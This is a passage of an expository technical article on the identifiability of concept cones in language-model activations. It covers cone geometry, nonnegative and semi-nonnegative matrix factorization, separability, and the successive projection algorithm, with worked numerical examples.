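# When multidimensional concept cones in network activations can be uniquely identified

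## What a concept cone is and what recovering it uniquely means

A concept cone is a set of directions in a neural network's internal activity that researchers take to represent a concept or a family of related concepts. The set is a cone because it contains every nonnegative combination of its members, so stretching one member or adding two together gives another member. Several methods in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how, now produce cones. Each method raises the question of whether a different cone would have fitted the same data equally well, which statisticians call the question of identifiability. This question arose long before its use with neural networks, in the analysis of chemical mixtures, remote-sensing images and survey tables, and much of the mathematics comes from that work.

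### From single directions to cones

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation, often several thousand numbers long, for each token (a word or part of a word). Geometrically, an activation is an arrow from the origin in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is where such an arrow points, regardless of its length.

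Much of interpretability assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a high-level concept such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction. A model has to represent far more features than activation space has dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation of how this is possible, which is superposition. The network represents features as overlapping, non-orthogonal directions, and the overlap makes them harder to recover. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the hypothesis does not imply that every concept has its own orthogonal direction, and that a direction derived from a finite set of contrasting examples may partly reflect other factors that happen to co-occur in them.

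A sentence can be French, angry and about football, each to some degree, but it is hard to see what a negative degree of a concept would mean. If each concept has a direction, and each input's activation is a sum of those directions with nonnegative weights, then the activations lie in a cone.

Researchers studying particular behaviours turned to cones after finding several directions where earlier work had reported one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions that control whether a model refuses a request, and Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to true and false statements. But a concept can need several dimensions without those dimensions forming a cone. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activation space as a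 collection of Gaussian regions, each with a centre and its own local directions of variation. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, use conceptors, which are graded collections of directions. In five language models, the extra directions preserved variation that the line between two class averages misses. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals reliably, and that several distinct directions do this about equally well. In general contexts, however, even five-dimensional subspaces fail to capture refusal. Showing that more than one direction works is therefore a weaker result than showing that there is a cone, which is in turn weaker than showing that the cone is unique.

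### The geometry of cones

The conic hull of vectors w₁, …, wᵣ is the set of all sums h₁w₁ + … + hᵣwᵣ with nonnegative coefficients h₁, …, hᵣ. For two vectors in a plane, it is the infinite wedge between them. The vectors are the generators of the cone, and the coefficients that produce an activation are its codes. If the columns of X are the activations in a data set, then X = WH, where the columns of W are the generators and the columns of H are the codes.

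A ray, or half-line from the origin, is an extreme ray of a cone if no combination of the cone's members outside the ray can produce it. For a pyramid that stands on its tip and extends upwards forever, the extreme rays are the slanting edges. A generator in the interior is not extreme, and deleting it leaves the cone unchanged.

A cone is pointed if it never contains both a nonzero vector and its negative. The pyramid is pointed. A half-plane is not pointed, because it contains both directions along its boundary line. The conic hull of three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees is not pointed either, because it fills the entire plane, and it has no edges. If every entry of W is nonnegative, the cone is guaranteed to be pointed because it lies in the nonnegative orthant (the region where all coordinates are zero or more, a quarter of the plane in two dimensions). The activations of language models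 usually have negative entries, so their generators must have them too, and the cone may not be pointed.

A cone is simplicial if its generators are linearly independent, meaning that no generator is a weighted sum of the others, even if weights can be negative. The standard example is the corner of a room, which has three edges in three dimensions. A flat cut through all three edges forms a triangle. The square pyramid is not simplicial because it has four edges in three dimensions.

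Room corners and pyramids are polyhedral cones, with finitely many generators and flat faces. A round cone has a curved side, like an ice-cream cone, and infinitely many extreme rays, so no finite list of generators produces it. One round cone serves as a measure of how widely codes spread. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, define it as the vectors x whose entries sum to at least √(r − 1) times the length of x. For r = 3, this cone fits inside the corner of the room and touches each of the three walls along a single line. Its side makes an angle of about 35 degrees with its central axis.

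### Three objects that share the name

Papers use "concept cone" for at least three things, and a uniqueness result for one does not apply to the others.

A concept cone is the conic hull (the set of all nonnegative combinations) of the generators, the directions that combine to produce the observed activations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines it this way for any method that learns a dictionary of directions with nonnegative codes. The most common such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of nonnegative codes, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies each code by a learned direction and adds the results. The generators are uniquely recoverable if the activations, together with the model's assumptions, allow only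 one set of them. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite findings that the same SAE can extract very different concepts from the same data when only the random seed changes. They are also concerned that turning "the same" concept up or down would then alter the activations differently in each case.

The cone of steering directions is defined by how its directions affect the model's behaviour. Steering adds a direction r to the activations x while the model runs, giving x + αr, where α sets the strength, in order to change what the model writes. Ablation removes the component of the activations along r, replacing x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is r scaled to unit length. Wollschläger and colleagues require every direction in the cone to make refusal more likely when added and to suppress it when ablated. The weights on the cone's generators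 are nonnegative because a negative weight could push the behaviour the other way. The search procedure requires the generators to be orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not a finding about the model.

This cone depends on what the later layers do with a changed activation, so X alone does not determine it, and its members need not resemble any activation that the model produces by itself. Another difference is that if every direction in a cone steers refusal, then so does every direction in any narrower cone inside it. A cone that passes the test therefore contains infinitely many smaller ones that also pass, so the uniqueness question is whether the measured changes in behaviour determine one largest cone in which every direction produces them.

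The third object, the cone of probe weights, comes from classification. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Its weight vector is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two classes. One can train the probe by logistic regression, or use the difference between the two class averages as the weight vector, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes. Each labelled example that the probe must classify correctly imposes one linear inequality on the weights. *Playing Billiard in Version Space* shows that the solutions to these inequalities form a convex polyhedral cone, with the threshold as one extra coordinate. Only the most stringent examples determine the cone's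 walls.

Here the labelled data determine the cone, because it is defined as the set of all weight vectors that classify every example correctly. With finitely many examples and a strict inequality for each, you can change any vector in the cone slightly without misclassifying anything. The labels therefore leave a range of weight vectors, even after ignoring differences in positive length, unless the training method adds a criterion for choosing among them.

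The cone of probe weights can be much wider than the cone of activations that contain the concept. Suppose the activations with some concept fill the angles from 20 to 70 degrees in a plane, and those without it fill the opposite angles, from 200 to 250 degrees. With the threshold at zero, every weight vector strictly between −20 and 110 degrees separates the classes. The cone of probe weights is therefore 130 degrees wide, while the activations with the concept span only 50 degrees. A probe that separates the classes can point almost 40 degrees away from the nearest activation that contains the concept.

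The best readout of a concept also need not point along its generator. If two generators of unit length point at 40 and 50 degrees, a probe that measures the first code and ignores the second must be perpendicular to the second generator. It therefore points at −40 degrees, 80 degrees away from the first generator, and needs a length of about 5.8 to return the right amount. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost orthogonal in general, but must align closely when both have lengths near 1. Anyone who treats a probe's weight vector as "the direction of the concept" is assuming something like this condition on the lengths.

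### What counts as the same answer

A factorization X = WH is never unique. For any invertible r × r matrix Q, (WQ)(Q⁻¹H) also equals WH, so the generators WQ with the codes Q⁻¹H reconstruct every activation equally well. Some of these alternatives are harmless. Q might only reorder the concepts, or it might double one generator and halve the matching codes, which only changes the scale. Fu and colleagues call a factorization model identifiable under a given condition if, whenever that condition holds, every solution differs from the true factors only by reordering and rescaling. With nonnegative codes, the scale factors must be positive, because a negative one would flip the sign of a whole row of H.

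If H were unconstrained, W could not be identified, because replacing W with WQ and H with Q⁻¹H would fit equally well for any invertible Q. Requiring H to be nonnegative rules out many choices of Q, since a typical Q makes some entry of Q⁻¹H negative. Whether it rules out enough depends on how the codes are spread and on how one selects a solution. Fu and colleagues stress that the same generating process can be identifiable under one selection rule and not under another. Uniqueness also assumes that the network builds its activations from nonnegative amounts of r generators. If it does not, W is unique only among solutions to the wrong model.

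Their example of what goes wrong compares five topics found in 1,683 news articles by a method with no known identifiability guarantee with five found by a method that has one. The second method's topics separate cleanly into the 1998 White House scandal, a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. The first method spreads words about the scandal across several topics. One would expect this from WQ when Q is not harmless, because each recovered generator is then a mixture of true ones. This is a single comparison, and the two methods differ in other ways too, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

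"Recovering the cone" can mean recovering the set, the generators or the codes. *Fast Conical Hull Algorithms for Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Kumar, Sindhwani and Kambadur, 2012) gives the basic result for the first two. A pointed cone with finitely many generators has exactly one set of extreme rays, which generate the whole cone and appear in any list of its generators. The set therefore determines the generators along its edges, up to length, but not any generators in its interior. For example, a cone in the plane with edges at 10 and 80 degrees is the same set whether or not there is a third concept at 45 degrees.

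If the cone is simplicial, each activation has exactly one code vector, and the three kinds of recovery either all succeed or all fail. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) accordingly treats the search for factorizations as a search for simplicial cones. When generators outnumber dimensions, an activation can have more than one code vector. Take four generators in three dimensions, a = (1, 0, 1), b = (0, 1, 1), c = (−1, 0, 1) and d = (0, −1, 1). They are the edges of a pointed pyramid, so the set determines all four. Yet a + c and b + d both equal (0, 0, 2). An activation at that point may contain the concepts a and c, or b and d, or half a unit of each of the four. A preference for few active concepts rules out the last possibility but cannot decide between the other two. SAEs normally have more generators than dimensions, so a correct dictionary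 would not by itself determine which concepts a given input contains.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose there are two concepts and a two-dimensional activation space, and the activations fill the angles from 20 to 70 degrees. A cone fits if its lower edge lies at 20 degrees or below and its upper edge at 70 or above, with less than 180 degrees between them. Every such cone rebuilds every activation with zero error. The cones differ in the codes they assign. With generators of unit length at angles α and β, an activation of unit length at angle θ has the codes sin(β − θ)/sin(β − α) and sin(θ − α)/sin(β − α), which gives:

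| Edges of the cone | Codes of the activation at 20° | Codes of the activation at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 20° and 70° | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| 10° and 80° | 0.92 and 0.18 | 0.61 and 0.61 |
| 0° and 90° | 0.94 and 0.34 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

Now suppose the true edges lie at 10 and 80 degrees. The smallest cone that fits the data has its edges on the outermost activations, so each edge is off by 10 degrees. Using this cone, we would also mistake the activation at 20 degrees for a pure case of the first concept. It actually contains about one part of the second concept to five parts of the first, and no input in the data is purer.

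Further activations between 20 and 70 degrees, however many, exclude no cones beyond those the outermost two already exclude. A single activation at 12 degrees, unless it was due to noise, would exclude every cone whose lower edge is above 12 degrees. Requiring nonnegative generators limits the lower edge to between 0 and 20 degrees and the upper edge to between 70 and 90. This still leaves a continuum of possible cones, and neither the data nor the constraint distinguishes the true one.

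The same thing happens with real data. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (Qi, van der Heijden and Prins, 2025) analyses a table of men and women counted by self-rated health, in five grades. Men make up 54.8 per cent of those who answered "very good" and 37.9 per cent of those who answered "very bad", with the other grades in between. Plotted with men on one axis and women on the other, the five grades span angles from about 39 to 59 degrees. In the smallest fitting cone, the two generators represent underlying groups with exactly those two proportions of men. In the largest cone with nonnegative generators, one group is all men and the other all women. With two generators, the smallest and largest cones are each unique, so choosing either is a workable rule. Both reproduce the table exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

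## Choosing a factorization model that fits the activations

The health survey data fit a range of cones because the model required only that generators and codes be nonnegative. A different model would have allowed a different range, so whether a cone is unique depends on what the model assumes about the signs of the entries, the number of generators, and the point from which the cone starts.

### The ambiguity that constraints must remove

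For any invertible r × r matrix B, X = WH can also be written as X = (WB)(B⁻¹H). Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) conclude from this in *Convex Efficient Coding* that factorization is a useful problem only with more structure, either constraints on the factors or a penalty that ranks them. B has r² degrees of freedom. Of these, r rescale the generators and the other r² − r mix them with one another. With 100 generators, 9,900 mixing parameters can change without affecting the fit.

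Suppose r equals the rank of X, which is the number of dimensions the activations occupy. Then every exact alternative to W has the form WB for some invertible matrix B, because both sets of generators span the same space. We can therefore judge a model by which matrices B its constraints exclude.

### Four models and the activations they describe

| Model | Constraints | Activations it can describe | What uniqueness needs |
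|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | W and H nonnegative | Nonnegative only | Enough zeros in W and H, or a selection rule |
| Semi-NMF | H nonnegative | Any sign | A selection rule |
| Simplex-structured | H nonnegative, each column sums to one | Any sign, as averages of r fixed points | A selection rule, or limits on W |
| Sparse overcomplete | H nonnegative and mostly zero, more generators than dimensions | Any sign | Conditions on the sparsity and the dictionary |

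A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero, so NMF applies directly to activations read just after one. It does not apply directly to the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output), because the residual stream has both positive and negative entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that preprocessing such activations to make them nonnegative may distort the structure of the space. For example, clipping the negative entries discards information, and adding a constant to every entry moves the data relative to the cone's tip.

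Semi-NMF avoids this by letting the entries of W take any sign. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses it for this reason. Semi-NMF is less useful on nonnegative data. Gillis and Kumar (2014) show in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the best semi-NMF of such data is almost always a simple transformation of the singular value decomposition, the standard way to find the best approximation without sign constraints. They question what semi-NMF adds in that case and suggest imposing more structure, such as sparse codes.

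In simplex-structured factorization, the codes of each activation sum to one. The activations are then weighted averages of r fixed points, so they lie in a convex hull with r corners instead of a cone with r edges. Vu Thanh (2024), in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, gives the example of a film viewer who behaves 80 per cent like one typical viewer and 20 per cent like another. This model suits activations that blend a few typical states, but it poorly describes concepts whose strengths vary independently, because more of one concept means less of the others.

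With nonnegative data, dividing each activation by the sum of its entries turns NMF into a model whose codes sum to one. Qi and colleagues prove that the NMF is unique if and only if this normalised model is. But Fu and colleagues point out that the conversion fails when W has negative entries. For instance, the entries of the generator (1, −1) sum to zero, so it can't be normalised. A theorem about codes that sum to one therefore does not automatically cover the residual stream, where activations can be negative.

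SAEs learn sparse overcomplete dictionaries. Rocchi and colleagues treat SAEs and concept bottleneck models (networks that must predict through a layer of human-named concepts) as solutions to the same problem under different regularization. The two methods therefore differ in how they choose among dictionaries that fit.

### Why semi-NMF alone is never unique

Let WH be any semi-NMF with linearly independent generators, and let T be any invertible matrix with nonnegative entries that does more than reorder and rescale. Let H′ = TH and W′ = WT⁻¹. The new codes H′ are nonnegative because T and H are, and the fit is the same because W′H′ = WT⁻¹TH = WH. Since W = W′T, every old generator is a nonnegative combination of the new ones, so the new cone contains the old one.

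The new cone is also strictly larger. Linearly independent generators span the extreme rays of their cone, so the two cones could be equal only if W′ were a reordered and rescaled W. The choice of T rules that out. Semi-NMF does not restrict the signs in W′, so the larger cone is also a valid solution, and one can repeat the step indefinitely.

Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, give an explicit family of such moves. For any α > 0, each generator wₖ moves to wₖ + α(wₖ − w̄), where w̄ is the average of the generators. If the original codes sum to one, adding α/r to each entry and dividing by 1 + α gives new codes that also sum to one. Simplex-structured factorization therefore has the same problem, and they call it "never identifiable" without further requirements.

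With two generators and α = 9, the codes of an input that used only the first concept change from 1 and 0 to 0.55 and 0.45. The reconstruction is identical, but someone reading the codes would conclude that the input expresses both concepts about equally. As α grows, each input's codes approach equal values, and the cone widens towards a half-space.

A selection rule is needed to choose among the cones that fit the activations exactly. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* penalizes the sum of the codes. This requires a limit on the generators' length, because otherwise doubling a generator and halving its codes would lower the penalty without changing the fit. In the earlier example in the plane, the activations fill the angles from 20 to 70 degrees and the generators have unit length. The codes of the activation at 20 degrees sum to 1.00 if the cone's edges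 are at 20 and 70 degrees, 1.11 if they are at 10 and 80, and 1.28 if they are at 0 and 90. Among cones that fit exactly, the penalty therefore selects the narrowest, which is unique but incorrect if the true edges are at 10 and 80 degrees. The minimum-volume criterion also favors small cones, but it can recover the true cone even when no activation lies on its edges, provided there are enough generators and the codes spread widely enough.

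Dorrell and colleagues study a different rule. They train an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with nonnegative codes, and penalise the squared size of the codes and the weights. For this form of semi-NMF, they derive the first necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery. Once their means are subtracted, the true codes must spread widely enough for their convex hull to enclose a certain ellipsoid, whose shape depends on the angles between the generators. In one of their examples, the autoencoder recovers the codes when the generators are orthogonal but mixes the same codes when the generators point partly in opposite directions, so well-spread codes are not enough by themselves.

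### How nonnegative generators can block the move

Let T have rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which is the move above with α = 1 and two generators. Its inverse has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Applying this inverse to the generators (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives (4, 0) and (0, 4). These are also nonnegative, so NMF allows the larger cone, and the original cone is not unique.

Applying the same transformation again turns the generators (4, 0) and (0, 4) into (6, −2) and (−2, 6), which NMF does not allow because they have negative entries. No other T can enlarge the cone within this constraint, because generators along the two axes already produce the entire nonnegative quadrant. The constraint doesn't rule out smaller cones, though, and only inputs on or near the edges can do that.

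In more dimensions, the generators must have some zero entries but need not lie along the axes. Vu Thanh and colleagues cite the necessary condition that no generator's set of nonzero entries contains another's. For any two concepts in a ReLU layer, each must therefore involve a neuron that is inactive for the other. The codes must satisfy the same condition, so each of the two concepts must also occur in some input without the other.

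These conditions are not sufficient. The same paper gives a 6 × 6 matrix built from three generators, each with two zeros in different places. Both W and H meet the conditions, but a second nonnegative factorization reproduces the matrix exactly. If the codes must sum to one, a suitable upper limit on the entries of W makes the factorization unique. A layer with bounded outputs, such as a tanh layer, already has such limits, but they help only if enough entries of the generators reach them.

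### Where the cone starts

All the rays of a cone start from one point, its apex. The equation X = WH places the apex at zero. Suppose there are just three activations, (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1), and consider what happens if we subtract a fixed vector from each:

| Vector subtracted | Activations after subtraction | Their conic hull | Generators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 1), (1, 4), (1, 1) | A wedge of about 62° | 2 |
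| (1, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, 0) | A wedge of 90° | 2 |
| (2, 2), the mean | (2, −1), (−1, 2), (−1, −1) | The whole plane | 3 |

If the apex is at zero, (1, 1) is an equal mixture of the two concepts, but if the apex is at (1, 1), the data could be two pure cases and an input that contains neither concept.

Subtracting the mean from any set of activations, as is routine before many other analyses, removes the cone. The centred activations sum to zero, so the negative of each one is the sum of all the others and lies in their conic hull. The hull then contains the negative of every vector in it. It therefore fills the space that the activations span and has no extreme rays, which are the edges a method would need to recover.

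Layer normalisation, which many networks apply between layers, first subtracts from each activation the mean of its entries. This is a projection, so it maps a cone to a cone with its apex still at zero, but it can merge generators. It also makes nonnegative generators impossible, because the entries now sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then moves each activation along its own ray, which also leaves the apex at zero. The learned offset that usually follows does shift the apex.

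SAEs commonly learn an offset too, so that x = Wh + b and the apex is at b. The data may not determine b, because x also equals W(h + c) + (b − Wc) for any nonnegative vector c. This change moves the apex back by Wc and adds c to every code. Preferring codes with zeros disfavors the change, because any concept with a positive entry in c would then appear in every input. In the result of Dorrell and colleagues, the autoencoder similarly recovers the codes only up to a constant shift, so a recovered code of zero need not mean that the concept is absent.

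Simplex-structured factorization avoids this difficulty because its codes sum to one, so adding a vector to every activation adds it to every generator and leaves the codes unchanged. Vu Thanh and colleagues give the example of film ratings, where relabelling a scale of 1 to 5 as 0 to 4 typically changes the NMF considerably but doesn't change their factorization, provided its limits shift too. Zero is a natural apex for ReLU activations because it means that no neuron is active, but there is no equally clear reason to treat zero in the residual stream as the absence of every concept.

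### How many generators

Semi-NMF can fit any data set exactly using one more generator than the rank of the data. Gillis and Kumar prove this by starting from an ordinary factorization, with codes of any sign, and adding a generator equal to minus the sum of the others. The generators then sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every code of an activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and this amount can be made large enough that no code is negative. They also prove that the extra generator is unnecessary only if all the nonzero activations lie strictly inside some half-space, which a linear program can check. Centred activations always fail this test. An exact fit with rank + 1 generators is therefore no evidence that the network builds its activations from nonnegative combinations.

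Reconstruction error gives little evidence about whether nonnegative codes are the right model, even when the fit is only approximate. The best semi-NMF with r generators is at least as accurate as the best approximation with r − 1 directions and unrestricted codes, and no more accurate than the best with r directions. At r = 100, its error therefore lies between the errors of the best unrestricted approximations with 99 and 100 directions, which are usually close.

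If r is larger than the number of generators needed to fit the data exactly, an exact fit is never unique, because a surplus generator can have all its codes at zero and point in any direction. With noisy data, the surplus generator will fit some of the noise instead. Vu Thanh and colleagues report that both NMF and simplex-structured factorization tend to overfit when r is too large. If r is too small, the generators have to combine concepts. The usual uniqueness theorems assume that r equals the rank of the noiseless data, so a claim of uniqueness should state r and how the researcher chose it.

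### Semi-NMF applied to a language model's neurons

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. An MLP block computes the activations of many neurons and multiplies them by an output matrix to get its contribution to the residual stream. The paper factorizes the neuron activations, so each generator is a weighted group of neurons, which the output matrix converts into a direction in the residual stream. The factorizations use r between 100 and 400 and the activations at each token of 200 generated sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts.

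To test whether a generator detects a concept, the researchers had a language model describe the inputs with the highest codes, then write new sentences that did or did not fit the description. More than three quarters of the generators matched the fitting sentences better than the others. The generators did about as well as large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features, although those small SAEs were hard to train. In steering, the generators outperformed the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or beat steering with the difference between class averages, which uses labelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, and notes that large-scale systematic comparisons remain limited.

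The generators for the seven days of the week also shared a core group of neurons. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying this core raised the model's scores for all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0, while amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score and lowered most of the others. Factorizing the generators themselves with progressively smaller r merged individual days into broader groups such as the weekend. Different values of r can thus give coarser or finer sets of concepts that still make sense.

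None of this tests whether the cone is the only one that fits. The steering score does not even test a generator's sign, because the researchers steered with both the direction and its negative and kept the better result. The sign matters because only the positive direction belongs to the concept in a cone.

Besides the fit, the choice of solution depends mainly on a limit on the generators. At each training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest 1 per cent of each generator's entries (5 per cent for GPT-2 Small) and sets the rest to zero. This can prevent the enlargement described above, much as zeros do in NMF, because subtracting part of one generator from another produces a vector that involves the neurons of both, which usually exceeds the limit. The limit should be least effective for generators that share most of their neurons, as those for related concepts tend to. The study does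 not prove any uniqueness result for this rule.

The starting point can also matter. The algorithm multiplies the current codes by correction factors, and Gillis and Kumar note that with such updates a code that reaches zero stays there. Shafran and colleagues compared a random start with two more structured ones and described the method as robust to initialisation because the average scores for detection and steering were similar. However, they did not match individual generators across the runs, and two different sets of generators can have the same average score.

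## Recovering the cone when some inputs express one concept alone

Recovery is easiest when the data set contains at least one pure input for every concept, meaning an input that uses that concept's generator and no other. The literature calls this condition separability. In terms of the codes, for each generator k, some column of H has a positive kth entry and zeros everywhere else. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) gives an equivalent geometric condition, that the conic hull of the codes is the whole nonnegative orthant. Separability constrains only H, so the generators can have entries of either sign, as they must in the residual stream.

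### Why pure inputs determine the cone

Every activation is a nonnegative combination of the generators, so the conic hull of the data lies inside the cone. Suppose that for each k some activation equals a·wₖ, with a > 0. Dividing that activation by a gives wₖ, so every generator lies in the hull. The hull therefore contains the whole cone, and the two are equal. If the generators are linearly independent, they lie along the extreme rays of the cone, so computing the extreme rays of the hull from X alone recovers the generators up to length.

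If the cone is pointed, the proof only requires that no generator is a nonnegative combination of the others. The generators can be linearly dependent, as in the square pyramid described earlier. Even a pure input does not help identify a generator in the interior of the cone, because some mixture of the other concepts has the same activation.

This guarantee of uniqueness holds only among separable factorizations. Semi-NMF always allows wider cones too, so assuming separability means choosing the smallest cone. That choice is correct only if the inputs treated as pure each express one concept alone.

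In remote sensing, separability is called the pure-pixel assumption, which means that each material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself. Topic models describe documents as mixtures of topics and use anchor words, which each have appreciable probability in only one topic. *Learning Topic Models – Going beyond SVD* gives the example of "401k", an American retirement plan. If each column of X is a document, requiring an anchor word puts a condition on a row of W. The counterpart in a network would be a neuron that only one concept activates. The same proof applied to the transpose of X then recovers H, but only if W is nonnegative.

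### A stick figure with four limbs

The name "separability" comes from *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* by Donoho and Stodden (2003), who applied the condition to pixels. They consider collections of images built by adding up parts, each of which can take several positions. Separability requires that each part in each position has a pixel that is nonzero only when that part is in that position. They also require the collection to contain every combination of positions. Their theorem states that, under these conditions, only one simplicial cone with one generator for each part in each position contains all the images and lies within both the nonnegative orthant and the span of the true generators.

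The test case is a set of 256 images of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Every image shows all four limbs, so no image expresses one concept alone. Recovering the cone therefore depends on the images covering every combination of limb positions. Suppose a solution had no generator for the left arm in its first position alone. Every generator that included this arm position would also include a position of another limb, so it could help build at most a quarter of the images with the arm in that position. Counting the images shows that a solution needs at least two of these combined generators for each single-position generator it lacks, which is impossible with 16 generators in total.

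A standard NMF program recovered all 16 limb positions, but several included faint copies of the torso. The torso violates the conditions for recovery because it appears in every image. Since each image shows the left arm in exactly one position, adding the torso to all four left-arm generators, or spreading it over the generators of several limbs, still reproduces every image exactly. Anything common to all the prompts in a data set, such as a shared template, could get mixed into concept generators in the same way.

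### Finding the pure inputs

The successive projection algorithm is a standard way to find the extreme rays. It requires activations on a common scale. If the activations are nonnegative, one can divide each by the sum of its entries. If they are signed, one can choose a vector u such that u·x is positive for every nonzero activation x, and divide each x by u·x. Such a vector exists whenever the nonzero activations lie strictly inside a half-space. After either rescaling, every activation is a weighted average of the rescaled generators. Scaling every activation to unit Euclidean length would not work, because the algorithm then selects activations by length.

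*On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) describes the remaining steps. The algorithm selects the longest column, removes every column's component along it, and repeats until it has selected r columns. The longest column is a generator because a weighted average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them.

In this example, the generators are (4, 0, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2), and there are five activations. The table shows each activation scaled so that its entries sum to 4, followed by its remaining length at the start of each round.

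| Activation | Codes | After scaling | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 0, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (4, 0, 0) | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B = (1, 3, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | (1, 3, 0) | 3.16 | 3.00 | 0 |
| C = (3, 3, 6) | 0, 0, 3 | (1, 1, 2) | 2.45 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| D = (5, 3, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | 2.92 | 1.50 | 0 |
| E = (7, 5, 4) | 1, 1, 2 | (1.75, 1.25, 1) | 2.37 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

The procedure selects A, B and C, the three pure inputs. Without the scaling, it would have started with E, a mixture of all three concepts, because E is the longest original activation.

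Successive projection can't select more columns than the rank of W, so on the square pyramid it stops after three of the four edges. A slower alternative is to use nonnegative least squares to fit each activation as a nonnegative combination of the others. D is half of A plus half of B after scaling, so it fits exactly and is not extreme. A does not fit, because every other activation has a positive second entry. Activations on the same ray must be merged first. Otherwise, two pure inputs for the same concept would each fit exactly as a multiple of the other, and the method would reject both. This method finds all the extreme rays of a pointed cone. If there are more than r, no separable factorization with r generators fits exactly.

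### Noise and outliers

Suppose three inputs express only the first concept, and noise changes their scaled activations to (3.8, 0.1, 0.1), (4.0, 0.1, −0.1) and (4.2, −0.2, 0). Their average is exactly the generator, but the procedure selects the third because it is the longest. *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection* (Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues, 2024) describes this outward bias as frequent, with most of the estimated generators falling outside the true shape.

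Closely related concepts are the hardest to recover, because the guarantee weakens as the generators approach linear dependence. Barbarino and Gillis measure this by dividing the length of the longest generator by the smallest singular value of W, which is near zero when some generator is almost a combination of the others. The worst-case error is proportional to the noise times the square of this ratio, and they prove that the square is unavoidable for three or more generators. The squared ratio is 1 for three unit generators at right angles, and it rises to about 66 if one of them tilts to within 10 degrees of another.

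In the example above, the squared ratio is about 4.8. With the constants that Jin and colleagues quote, the error is at most about 380 times the noise, provided the noise in each activation is below about 0.0012. The scaled activations have lengths between 2 and 4, so the guarantee covers almost no realistic noise. The procedure often does better than its guarantee, but one has to show this by simulation. Transforming the space first so that the generators are closer to orthogonal makes the worst-case error grow with the ratio instead of its square.

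A single outlier can distort the recovered cone more than noise in every activation. Suppose there is a sixth activation, F, whose scaled value is (0, 1, 3). It lies outside the true cone, perhaps because the model processes that token unusually. The procedure still selects A first, but in the second round it selects F, whose length of 3.16 exceeds B's. It selects B in the third round and so misses C, the third true generator. The cone through A, B and F contains all six activations, so the reconstruction error is zero. However, C now appears to be a mixture of 67 per cent F, 22 per cent A and 11 per cent B, although it expresses the third concept alone.

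Jin and colleagues reduce such errors by projecting the data onto the best-fitting flat surface of the right dimension, then replacing each point with the average of its neighbours and deleting points that have too few. In practice they require at least three points in a neighbourhood, counting the point itself. This would remove F, but it would also remove a genuine pure input if the data contain only one or two like it. Researchers using this method should therefore collect many pure inputs for each concept, for instance by writing variants of the same prompt.

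### Whether activations contain pure inputs

A prompt written to express only anger still has a language, a syntax, and token positions. If the network represents these properties along their own directions, those directions are generators too, and the prompt is not pure. Separability would even require an input that expresses only syntax. The purity of a prompt is therefore an empirical claim, and its author's intent is weak evidence for it.

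Suppose that two generators have unit length and that the purest input for each concept is only 80 per cent pure, with codes of 0.8 and 0.2. Successive projection then returns these inputs as the generators, with the following errors:

| Angle between true generators | Error in each edge | Angle between recovered edges |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 5.9° | 18.3° |
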